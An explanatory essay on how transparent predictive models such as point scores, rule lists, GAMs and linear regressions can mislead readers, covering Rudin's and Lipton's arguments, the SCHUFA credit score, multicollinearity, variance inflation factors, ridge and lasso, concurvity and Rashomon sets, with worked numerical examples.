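# How simple, transparent models can still mislead their readers

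## What a transparent model shows and what readers want to know

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a guess about something nobody knows yet. Each fact is a *feature*, such as a person's age or the number of late payments on a credit file. The model predicts an *outcome*, such as default on a loan or death within a year. A training algorithm uses past cases with known outcomes to find a calculation that would have predicted those outcomes well. In a large neural network, that calculation involves millions or billions of numbers, and no one can follow it. A *transparent model* displays its whole calculation in a form meant for people to read, such as a short equation, a table of points or a few if-then rules.

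Many researchers hold that decisions about liberty, health or credit should use transparent models wherever possible. Their critics accept that anyone can read a transparent model's calculation, but doubt that reading it means understanding the decision, the data behind it, or the world the data came from.

### The main forms

The simplest form is the *linear model*. It multiplies each feature by a number, the feature's *weight* (also called a coefficient), and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual variant is *logistic regression*, where the sum gives the logarithm of the odds and a fixed formula turns that into a probability. Take an invented model of loan default with two features:

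log-odds of default = −2 + 0.5 × (late payments) − 0.02 × (income in thousands)

For an applicant with three late payments and an income of 50,000, the sum is −2 + 1.5 − 1 = −1.5. The probability is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18 per cent. A fourth late payment would raise the sum to −1 and the probability to about 27 per cent.

A *point score* is a linear model with small whole numbers for weights, so a doctor or a clerk can do the sum without a computer. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes one that screens patients for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if the index reaches 40, and −6 for being female. A total above 1 means a referral for testing.

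Lenders use point scores on a far larger scale. In March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA replaced a method that used about 250 data points with a score based on twelve criteria. The new score ranges from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA advertises it as "completely transparent". According to PwC Legal, a consumer with no payment disruptions on file gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a disruption gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two.

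A *generalized additive model*, or GAM, keeps the addition and gives up the straight lines. Each feature has its own curve, and the model adds the heights of the curves:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

In the loan example, the curve for late payments might be 0.9 for one, 1.3 for two and 1.5 for three or more. The applicant above would still get 18 per cent, but a fourth late payment would now change nothing. A reader can see this at once from a plot of the curve.

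*Decision trees* work by questions. Does the applicant have three or more late payments? If not, predict repayment. If so, is the income below 30,000? Predict default if it is and repayment if it is not. A *rule list* is a one-sided tree, a chain of if-then-else statements in which the first condition that holds decides the case. The example that comes up most in this debate is from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, and an algorithm called CORELS found it in records from Broward County, Florida:

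- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses that list to make a point about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts consult on bail and parole. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors and its formula is a trade secret. On the Florida data the short list has similar rates of true and false positives. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if, like COMPAS, its owner keeps it secret. The usual remedy is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. Rudin's essay, which came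 out in a journal in 2019, argues that for high-stakes decisions people should give up this remedy and build transparent models from the start. (Her own word is "interpretable", which also covers some models too large to display whole.)

The argument for transparent models starts with accuracy, because a hospital or court would have a reason to use black boxes if they predicted better. Rudin denies that transparency necessarily reduces accuracy, at least for structured data, such as a spreadsheet with a meaningful quantity in each column. In her work on electrical grid failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models to find faults in the data, then repairing those faults, brought much larger gains. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it, but an additive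 model predicted just as well. Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects. However, the argument requires only that accurate transparent models often exist, and Rudin allows that there may be some applications where they do not.

An explanation with perfect fidelity would match the black box in every case and make it redundant, so any explanation worth having separately must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases misdescribes a tenth of them. Even an explanation that matches the outputs can misdescribe the calculation, because two models can arrive at the same outputs from different features. For example, most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Since both features correlate with race in the data, a stand-in model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested because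 they are black, even though the original model doesn't use race. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

This premise applies only to explanations that are stand-in models, which is how Rudin defines the term. A partial statement about a black box can be exactly true without standing in for it. An example is the statement that every applicant with two particular features is refused, whatever else is in the file.

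Three practical premises fill out the case:

- Explanations leave out too much. A heat map over a photograph marks where an image classifier is looking. Rudin shows two maps for the same picture, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially alike.
- People deciding a case often know things the model does not. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to add that by hand, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it. With the formula in front of them they would see the gap.
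- Long forms breed mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 of them has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

A transparent model avoids the fidelity problem because there is no second, explanatory model that could differ from it. Rudin writes that such models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". She suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a transparent model performs equally well.

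### Three senses of transparency

Two years before Rudin's essay, Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three possible meanings of the word.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take the whole model's inputs and weights and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time, as is easy with the sleep apnea score. *Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Even a linear model with only five terms fails this test if its features are anonymous, or if engineers have combined and rescaled them many times. Lipton's remaining sense, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns training. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but nobody has such a guarantee for deep networks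 in general.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Rudin and colleagues give an example of a readable tree produced by a poor search. On a standard test dataset, the classic tree-building algorithm CART, which picks its splits one at a time and never revises them, produced a tree with 16 end points and 69 per cent accuracy on new cases. GOSDT, an algorithm that optimises the whole tree, found one with 9 end points and 73 per cent accuracy. A reader could trace every path through the larger tree without suspecting that a smaller, more accurate one existed.

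Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are interpretable by nature, since any of them can grow too large for a person to follow. Interpretability also depends on whether the model's form suits the subject. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of points on a plane that belong to one class above the diagonal y = x and to another below it. A linear model can represent this boundary with one line. A tree that splits on one coordinate at a time has to approximate it with a staircase, and a staircase of fifty equal steps touching the diagonal still misclassifies 1 per cent of evenly spread points. Each step is a readable rule, but someone who reads all fifty may not notice the diagonal.

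The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* says that anyone who claims interpretability should first define it. Rudin does not dispute most of this. She and her colleagues add that no single definition will work, that the right constraints vary by field, and that *sparsity*, the use of few features or rules, is usually only one part of interpretability.

### Five questions about one patient

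Suppose a 62-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 33 takes the sleep apnea screen. Her points are 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4. She and her doctor might look to that table for answers to several different questions.

Anyone can work out the model's output from the table alone. The total is above 1, so she screens positive.

Her age and hypertension were enough to settle the result. Together they are worth 8 points, and the only deduction in the table is 6, so any patient with both has at least 2 points and screens positive, whatever their sex or weight. Her weight added 2 points, but she would have screened positive without them. The doctor can work this out from the table, but has to consider the totals she would have had with a different sex or weight as well as add up her actual score. This is quick with five rows but can be hard in larger models. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models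 and Explanations* (2025) reports that a path through a decision tree can include any number of features that the prediction did not need.

A researcher might look at the same table and ask which features carry information about sleep apnea. This is a question about patients, and the weights are an unreliable answer to it, because each one reflects what a feature contributes once the other features are already in the sum. Stefan Haufe and colleagues, who work on brain data, argue that a feature can have a large weight and no relation to the outcome. A feature's absence from the table is equally unreliable evidence that it carries no information. Rudin and colleagues describe a model whose weights begin 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and fall to 0.05. Rounding to whole numbers leaves weights of 5 and 6 and sets the rest to zero, although the dropped features may together have mattered a good deal.

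Asking what would happen if a feature were changed can be a question about the score or about the patient, and people confuse the two. If the nurse had ticked the hypertension box by mistake, correcting it would take the total from 4 to 0 and the patient would screen negative. Small whole numbers make this kind of check easy, which Rudin and colleagues list among the merits of point scores. The patient, however, probably wants to know whether treating her blood pressure would lower her risk of apnea. The table contains no evidence about that. Tablets could improve her score without changing her breathing. Lipton warns that the associations a model learns need not be causal, and mentions that the weight on flu vaccination can change sign depending on which other features are in the model.

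Finally, someone may ask whether a *protected characteristic*, an attribute such as sex or ethnicity on which the law restricts unequal treatment, affects the result. Here it does, because being female subtracts 6 points. Displaying the model helps in such cases. Rudin recalls a parole score from 1928 in which being a "recent immigrant" counted against a prisoner, which anyone reading the table could see. If the designers deleted the row for sex, the table would look neutral, but women and men could still get different totals, depending on how age, weight and hypertension vary between them. The doctor would need data on patients to find out. Rudin makes the same point about race, which the models leave out but which correlates with the features they keep.

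### The general form of the critics' argument

Put in premises, the argument runs like this:

1. The display of a transparent model lets a reader work out the output for any case.
2. Readers take the display to tell them more: which facts settled a case, which features are informative, what a change would bring about, and whether a protected characteristic plays a part.
3. To find out which facts settled a case, a reader has to reason further about the model. The other matters generally call for facts about the data or the world that are not in the display.
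4. So a reader can follow the calculation perfectly and still be wrong about the decision, the data or the world, with nothing on the page to warn them.

The third premise has support from people with no stake in the debate over black boxes. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish understanding a model's structure from understanding its scientific content, and call ease of computation "orthogonal" to content. Their example is Newton's law of gravity, which is just as easy to read if the gravitational constant is replaced with the number 1. They say that shallow trees and simple linear models may well have scientific content, but that someone has to check it against knowledge of the subject.

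Philosophers of science disagree about how far such checking can go. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that some regard a predictive model's parameters as instruments without meaning, while others think we can learn about the world from a model as long as we can assess the link between the two. On either view, displaying the model does not establish that link. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that predicting a model's output is not enough even for understanding the model, and that its variables must also mean the same to the user as they do inside it.

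Defenders can accept nearly all of this. Rudin says that "explanation" in her essay refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and an appendix adds that the importance of a feature in a purely predictive model does not reflect a causal relationship. Rudin and colleagues say that transparent models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and that reading one may lead a user to distrust it. The case against black boxes needs only the first premise. The patient and her doctor would have the same questions about a black box, and less information to answer them with. Some of the defenders' wording does suggest more, such as the statement by Rudin and colleagues that rules give "human-understandable reasons for each prediction". By that wording, the patient's weight would count as a reason in the sleep apnea table, although it was not one.

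The second premise is a claim about people, and the law has already had to consider what they need. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the firm behind the assessment told her only that certain data had been weighted equally. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would count as one. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. A twelve-row point score would make that easy, but she would learn only how the model's output would change, not whether the changed data would make her a better payer.

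SCHUFA's new score offers some evidence of what people ask when the points are public. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) reviewed cases that reached advice centres between March and May 2026 and found people whose scores had dropped, sometimes sharply, when the system changed, although they could see no change in their own behaviour. They can recompute the new score from the table of points, but the table doesn't show why the old method rated them higher or which score describes them better. The review doesn't show how common this confusion is, because people who seek advice are not a representative sample of the public. SCHUFA also uses scores that consumers do not see, according to ntv's *Bericht* (2026). Schaaf (2026) notes in *Schufa* that since 20 November the company has had to disclose what influences its score most, which brings it closer to telling people which facts decided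 their case.

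## Unstable weights when features are correlated

People usually read a weight in a linear model as the change in the prediction when that feature rises by one unit and every other feature stays the same. This is always true of the formula. But people generally also take the size of the weight as a measure of how much the feature matters, and its sign as the direction in which it matters. That makes sense only if another sample of past cases would have produced roughly the same weight, which it often would not when two features move together.

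Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long patients will stay from two blood markers of inflammation that nearly always rise and fall together. Patients with high values on both stay longer. To work out how much of the extra stay to attribute to each marker, the hospital would need patients who are high on one and low on the other, and it has almost none. The training algorithm still has to give each marker a weight. It sets the two weights using the slight differences between the markers, and chance variation in length of stay is easily larger than the effect of those differences.

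Statisticians call correlation among features *multicollinearity*. *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) suggests that the usual reading of a weight may be correct when the features are "really independent". Requiring independence in every case would be too strict, because mild correlation does little harm. A short formula shows how much any degree of correlation destabilizes the weights.

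### The variance inflation factor

We assume every feature is standardised (rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1). The usual training method, least squares, picks the weights that minimise the total squared error. The *noise* is the part of the outcome that the features cannot account for. The variance of a weight measures how much it would differ from one sample of n cases to the next. With a single feature, that variance is the noise variance divided by n times the variance of the feature, so the weight is less stable when the feature hardly varies, because the data then contain little information about its effect.

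With several features, least squares can estimate a feature's weight only from the part of that feature that the others do not predict. Let R² be the share of the feature's variance that the best linear prediction from the other features accounts for. The leftover part has a variance of 1 − R², so

variance of the weight = noise variance / (n × (1 − R²))

If the feature is uncorrelated with the others, R² is 0 and the variance is just the noise variance divided by n. The ratio between the two cases is the *variance inflation factor*, or VIF:

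VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

By convention a VIF above 10, which means an R² above 0.9, is a sign of trouble. The standard error of a weight is the square root of its variance, so a VIF of 10 makes it about three times as large. (For logistic regression the formula is only approximate, but the weights become unstable in the same way.)

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients. Each marker adds one day for every standard deviation above average, so both true weights are 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 days. With two features, R² is the square of the correlation between them.

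| Correlation between markers | VIF | Standard error of each weight | Chance that a given weight is negative | Standard error of the two weights' sum | Patients needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | practically none | 0.28 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.64 | 6% | 0.20 | 1,026 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 1.42 | 24% | 0.20 | 5,025 |

At a correlation of 0.99, each marker gets a negative weight in about a quarter of samples. The two weights are almost never both negative, because when one is too low, the other tends to be too high. So in nearly half of all samples, one of the markers appears to shorten hospital stays. One sample might give weights of 2.4 and −0.4, and the next −0.4 and 2.4.

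The sum of the weights hardly changes, so a patient one standard deviation above average on both markers gets a prediction of about two extra days from either model. Errors in the weights increase the squared error of the predictions, but for patients like those in the sample, the average increase doesn't depend on the correlation. It is the noise variance times the number of features divided by n, here 4 × 2 / 100 = 0.08, on top of a noise variance of 4 that no model can remove. The hospital therefore couldn't tell from checking the predictions that its weights were close to arbitrary.

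### Superconductors and glass

Real datasets can be much worse than this. In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear models to two physics datasets. In the first, the outcome is the temperature below which each of 21,263 superconductors loses its electrical resistance. The 81 features are the number of chemical elements in the material plus ten summaries (such as the mean, geometric mean and range) of each of eight atomic properties. In the second, the outcome is how far each particle will move in a simulated liquid that is turning into glass. The 60 features are six properties of the particle's surroundings, each averaged over ten different distances. Both feature sets contain many near-duplicates, which is normal when researchers compute features by formula.

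The physicists drew 500 random samples of each dataset, with ten cases for every feature, and refitted the model each time. The weights often varied between samples by at least their average size. In the superconductor data, one version of the average atomic radius had a VIF of around 10,000, which corresponds to an R² of 0.9999 and a standard error 100 times what it would be without correlation. The same feature had one of the largest weights in the model, so anyone ranking features by weight would have put it near the top. The glass data had even higher VIFs.

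With 200 cases per feature, the weights varied less between samples, as the formula predicts. The models explained about 74 per cent of the variance in both the training data and fresh data, so they were not overfitting. Yet near-duplicate features still had weights of opposite sign. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass rise and fall together, and each alone correlates with the critical temperature in the same direction, but one had a positive weight in the model and the other a negative one.

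More data cannot cure this, because sampling error is no longer the cause. With two standardised features whose correlation is r, one can rewrite the model in terms of their sum and their difference. These are the two eigenvectors of the correlation matrix. The matching eigenvalues, 1 + r and 1 − r, are the variances of the sum and the difference after each has been scaled to unit length. At r = 0.99 they are 1.99 and 0.01, since near-duplicates hardly ever differ. Least squares finds how each combination goes with the outcome and divides by its eigenvalue. Suppose the two features have correlations of 0.60 and 0.59 with the outcome, known exactly. The weights are then

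(0.60 + 0.59) / (2 × 1.99) ± (0.60 − 0.59) / (2 × 0.01) = 0.30 ± 0.50

or 0.80 and −0.20. The two features are almost equally good predictors, but dividing by 0.01 turns a tiny gap between their correlations into a difference of sign.

The same eigenvalue explains why wrong weights hardly reduce the accuracy of predictions. In the hospital example, replacing the true weights of 1 and 1 with 3 and −1 changes each prediction by twice the difference between the markers. That difference has a variance of only 0.02, so the average squared error rises from 4 to 4.08. Sharma and colleagues compare directions with small eigenvalues to the "soft modes" of a physical system, which can move a long way with little energy. They also show that in a longer row of features, where neighbours resemble each other most, the combinations with the smallest eigenvalues alternate in sign along the row, and the smaller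 the eigenvalue, the faster they alternate. The smallest eigenvalue was 0.00005 in the superconductor data and about 0.00000000000002 in the glass data.

It isn't obvious that alternating weights are wrong. The gap between a mean and a geometric mean grows as the atoms in a material become more unequal in mass, so the model may be using the pair to measure inequality, which could well matter. Sharma and colleagues require physically similar features to have similar weights before anyone interprets them. That is a standard for doing physics, and a statistician could reply that each weight correctly describes what its feature adds once the other is in the model. Both positions seem defensible. But someone who goes down the list one line at a time, and concludes that heavier atoms raise the critical temperature and then that they lower it, has misread the model on either view. (Suppressor variables,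 which come up later, are a relative of this case.)

### Ridge regression

The standard remedy is *ridge regression*. It adds a penalty to the squared error, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and a number α sets how heavy the penalty is. In the calculation above, its whole effect is to add α to each eigenvalue before dividing. An eigenvalue of 1.99 hardly notices an α of 0.1, while one of 0.01 becomes eleven times as large. Here are the weights for the same two features, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.59 with the outcome, at four penalties:

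| Penalty α | Weight of first feature | Weight of second feature | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.361 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.360 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.316 |

The first three models predict almost equally well, but the second feature's weight is negative in the first model, near zero in the second, and almost as large as the first feature's weight in the third (α = 0.1).

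Ridge regression does make the weights more stable. On small samples of physics data, Sharma and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.1 made the weights vary much less and removed most of the alternation in sign. They also proved that, with a penalty of α, the largest VIF (in a version adapted to ridge) can't exceed 1/(4α), so a penalty of 0.025 guarantees a VIF of at most 10. The largest VIFs followed much the same pattern in five datasets from outside the main study, including wine quality, household energy use and the popularity of online news.

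The ridge penalty, α, is hard to choose. In *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already tracked the weights of a larger glass model, with 276 features, as the penalty changed. Over several orders of magnitude, the weights rose, fell and crossed zero chaotically, while prediction accuracy stayed flat. Earlier glass studies had picked the penalty that predicted best, but when accuracy barely changes, that choice is almost random. Sharma, Liu and colleagues tentatively settled on 0.1, near the point where accuracy begins to drop, using a rule of thumb about how uneven the eigenvalues may be. Their later paper says there is no fundamental reason to prefer one value for interpreting the weights.

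With no penalty, a ridge weight measures what its feature adds to the others. At very large penalties, the weights become proportional to each feature's own correlation with the outcome, regardless of the other features. In between, the penalty strength α determines how close a weight is to each of these quantities.

Stable weights can also be wrong. In the hospital example, with a correlation of 0.99 and no sampling error, ridge with a penalty of 0.1 gives weights of 0.95 and 0.95 when the true weights are 1 and 1. When the true weights are 2 and 0, so that the second marker contributes nothing, it gives 1.04 and 0.86. The penalty builds in an assumption that similar features should get similar weights, which may be sensible but does not come from the patient data.

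### Dropping and merging features

The hospital could drop one marker. At a correlation of 0.99, the remaining one gets a weight of about 1.99, with a standard error of 0.20. Predictions even improve slightly, because estimating one weight instead of two removes more error than losing the marker adds. The prediction error exceeds the noise variance by 0.06 instead of 0.08. Dropping a marker is probably the right choice for a small hospital that wants only predictions. But the remaining weight now stands for both markers. A reader would see a model in which the first marker adds two days and the second doesn't appear, though the hospital could just as well have kept the second.

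The meaning of a weight can change at much lower correlations too. In *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors*, Gregorich, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021) reanalysed lung scans of 176 Covid patients, using two measurements to predict severe disease: the volume of hazy tissue and the volume of dense tissue. The correlation between them was 0.76 and the VIF only 1.75. When dense tissue was the only predictor, each extra unit nearly doubled the odds of severe disease (an odds ratio of 1.94). When hazy tissue was added to the model, the odds ratio for dense tissue fell to 0.99, which is almost no association. Both figures are correct, because the second compares patients with the same volume of hazy tissue. The model with hazy tissue alone separated severe from mild cases as well as the model with both, so a hospital could drop dense tissue without losing that ability, but its absence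 from the model would not mean that dense tissue is harmless.

Many researchers let software make the choice by dropping one of any two features whose correlation exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.90. *Resolving Interpretation Challenges in Machine Learning Feature Selection*, a paper on pain data, argues that this decides too early which features are relevant and can remove one that belongs to the biological pathway under study. High correlations are common enough in medicine for this to matter. In one of the paper's examples, levels of the cough medicine dextromethorphan in blood and urine had a correlation of 0.934.

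A different penalty, the *lasso*, grows with the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, but it does not reliably remove near-duplicate features. In the 276-feature glass model, the lasso versions with three, four, five and seven features all kept two features whose correlation was 0.99. Cutting the list to ten features also lowered the correlation between predicted and actual movement from 0.88 to 0.74. The selected features can also change from sample to sample, which the next section covers.

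Merging correlated features is a gentler remedy. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* combines pain and opioid use, which naturally go together in patients with prostate cancer, into one feature with three categories. The guide gives multicollinearity as a reason to merge correlated features, but the correlation here was only 0.36. If treated as an ordinary correlation, that would inflate the standard errors by only about 7 per cent, so instability was a minor concern. A better reason for merging is that the combined feature predicted best. However, the merged model no longer shows readers separate weights for being in pain and for taking opioids.

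Sometimes the best solution is to express the same information differently. Gregorich and colleagues take a model that predicts a marker of inflammation from two blood counts, neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) and all white cells together. Their correlation is 0.982 and the VIF is 28. Replacing the total with the count of all *other* white cells lowers the VIF to 1.8. If b and c are the original weights, the change is only algebra:

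b × neutrophils + c × total = (b + c) × neutrophils + c × (total − neutrophils)

Replacing the total white cell count with the count of other white cells leaves every patient's prediction unchanged. The old neutrophil weight, b, described the effect of having more neutrophils with the same total, and therefore fewer white cells of other kinds. Few patients differ in that way alone. The new weight, b + c, describes the effect of having more neutrophils with the same number of other cells, which is closer to what a doctor would want to know and much easier to estimate. The weight c has the same value and standard error as before, although its VIF is fifteen times lower. A low VIF can therefore come from how the features are defined as well as from better information.

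This works when someone knows the subject well enough to find a meaningful combination. Principal component analysis automatically finds uncorrelated combinations for any dataset, but they may not mean anything. In the glass data, one of the first five combinations closely matched the local density of particles, but the last three of these had no clear physical meaning. The first, which captured the most variation in the features, was almost unrelated to how far the particles moved.

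### Curves that cancel out

The curves of a generalized additive model give correlated features more ways to substitute for one another. The equivalent problem is called *concurvity*. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) define concurvity as perfect when there are curves, one per feature and not all zero, whose heights add up to the same constant for every case in the data. Anyone could add those curves to a fitted model and adjust its constant without changing any prediction. In practice the sum is only roughly constant, so the predictions change, but only slightly.

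The VIF can miss concurvity. Suppose one feature is a patient's temperature minus the normal temperature, and a second is the absolute value of that difference. If the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, the two features have a linear correlation of zero and a VIF of 1. If the outcome depends linearly on the second feature alone, a GAM can fit it with a straight line for the second feature and a flat line for the first, a V-shape for the first and a flat line for the second, or half of each. Siems and colleagues trained a neural additive model, a GAM whose curves are small neural networks, on artificial data of this kind. The model used both features, and the heights of its two curves had a correlation of 0.92.

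They then trained 60 such models on a standard dataset of Californian house prices, changing only the networks' random starting values. The importance of median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, was about the same in every run. The importance of strongly related features, such as latitude and longitude, varied a lot. The curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, so someone looking at the plots would see two strong opposing effects even though the two features together had little effect.

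To remedy this, they penalise correlation between the curves. The penalty made the importances steadier and flattened both of the cancelling curves, but it raised prediction error by about 10 per cent. They describe this as maintaining high accuracy, which seems generous because the case for transparent models rests partly on the claim that they lose little or no accuracy.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, doubt that steadier curves are always more informative. If two features are identical, the penalised model arbitrarily uses one and ignores the other. The Californian results fit this description, because with the penalty, the importances of latitude and longitude each split into two clusters, depending on which feature a run had favoured. The penalty also measures only linear correlation. In an artificial example where the outcome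 depends mainly on the smaller of two feature values, Zhang and colleagues found that the penalised curves still depended on each other nonlinearly, so nobody could tell from them what each feature contributed. They would rather give experts several good models to compare, an idea that leads to the Rashomon set in the next section.

### What standard errors can and cannot reveal

Someone who only wants predictions can ignore this instability as long as new cases resemble the old ones. But suppose a new drug suppresses the hospital's first marker and leaves the second alone. Patients will start to arrive with the first marker one standard deviation below average and the second one standard deviation above. Their true expected stay is average because the effects cancel. The model with weights 2.4 and −0.4 predicts 2.8 days less than average, while the model with the weights reversed predicts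 2.8 days more, even though both looked equally accurate on the old patients.

Defenders of linear models can also point out that statisticians have known about the problem for decades and that the standard error already reflects it. A weight of 2.4 with a standard error of 1.42 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 5.2, which is too wide to support a strong conclusion. The standard error is a better guide than the VIF because it also reflects the amount of data and noise. *Overcoming the inconsistences of the variance inflation factor* (2020) notes that a VIF above 10 does not imply a large variance if the sample is big or the noise small. In the hospital example, the standard error falls back to 0.20 with 5,025 patients, even though the VIF is still 50.

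This is a good reply for a trained reader who has the full regression output, but it doesn't cover every case. With 100 patients and a correlation of 0.99, each marker on its own fails the usual significance test in about nine samples out of ten. A reader might conclude that neither marker matters, even though the sum of their weights is ten standard errors from zero. Seeing this requires knowing how the errors in the two weights are related, which a table of separate standard errors leaves out. Standard errors also wouldn't alert a reader to the problem in the superconductor model, which had ample data and precise weights of opposite sign. Under ridge regression, a small standard error shows only that the weights are stable.

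Many readers never see the standard errors. For *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study*, Jones, Barnett and Vagenas (2025) had statisticians review 95 randomly chosen health papers published in *PLOS ONE* in 2019. The weights appeared in 81 per cent of the papers, but only 58 per cent gave any measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error or confidence interval. Of the 64 papers whose models had more than one feature, 13 reported a check for multicollinearity. Some of the others may have checked without telling readers.

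These research papers were written for people with some statistical training. A patient or a loan applicant usually gets less information about a model. The sleep apnea score in the previous section gives 4 points for hypertension and 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, two conditions that often occur together. The table lists the points without standard errors or correlations, so someone who reads only the table cannot tell whether a different sample of patients would have produced 2 points for hypertension and 4 for body mass index.

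## Different simple models that predict equally well

The weights in the previous section were unstable mostly because of chance, since another sample of patients would have produced different weights. But many different models can also fit a single dataset about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film in which four people testify about the same violent incident. They report the same facts but tell very different stories of what happened.

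### The Rashomon set

To make the idea exact, choose a class of models F, such as all decision trees with up to seven end points, and a measure of loss, such as the share of cases a model gets wrong. Let f* be the model in the class with the lowest loss on the data. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose loss is within a tolerance ε of that:

R(F, ε) = { f in F : Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε }

If the best tree gets 27 per cent of cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, every tree with an error of up to 28 per cent belongs to the set. Rudin and colleagues suggest an ε small enough that the extra loss has little practical significance. Definitions vary somewhat. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures loss against a reference model instead of the best one, and *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) requires models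 to be close on several performance measures at once.

The models in a Rashomon set are all compared on the same data. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) contrasts this with algorithmic stability, which concerns how a fitted model responds to changes in the data. In the hospital example, the two blood markers have a correlation of 0.99, the true weights are 1 and 1, and the noise variance is 4. With unlimited data, the hospital would know the best weights exactly. Changing them to 1 + d and 1 − d would raise the average squared error by 0.02d². If ε is 1 per cent of the lowest possible squared error, or 0.04, d can be as large as 1.41. The weights 2.41 and −0.41 are therefore in the Rashomon set, as are −0.41 and 2.41, even though the sampling error that produced such pairs earlier is gone.

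### Breiman's equations and Hoadley's scorecards

Ties also arise when an analyst picks a few features from many. Breiman imagines 30 candidate features and a search for the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have a squared error within 1 per cent of the lowest. He gives three that might turn up:

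- y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇
- y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂
- y = −76.7 + 9.3x₂ + 22.0x₇ − 13.2x₈ + 3.4x₁₁ + 7.2x₂₈

The equations use fourteen features in total, and only x₈ appears in more than one equation, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another. Someone who saw only the second equation would not know that x₈ or x₁₂ could be useful. Breiman gives the equations as an illustration and names no dataset, but he reports similar results from experiments. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only its starting values, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

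Near-ties help explain why automatic feature selection is so unstable. When many models have nearly the lowest loss, a slight change in the data can change which one has the lowest. Breiman removed a random 2 or 3 per cent of the cases and got quite different trees with almost the same test error. In the published discussion of his paper, Bradley Efron recalled hepatitis data in which even the most frequently selected feature was selected in only 59 per cent of resampled datasets. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) found similar instability in housing data, where the lasso chose different features in each part of the data at similar accuracy.

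Bruce Hoadley, another discussant, saw this effect while building credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO). He had data on 36 borrower characteristics, and every scorecard he fitted with 27 to 36 of them performed the same on test cases. He kept the one with 27. Only one of its 162 weights was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, yet the scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. From such experience, Hoadley concluded that for any accurate model in which a feature is important, someone could build an equally accurate model without it. This requires other features to carry the same information, as they often do in credit files.

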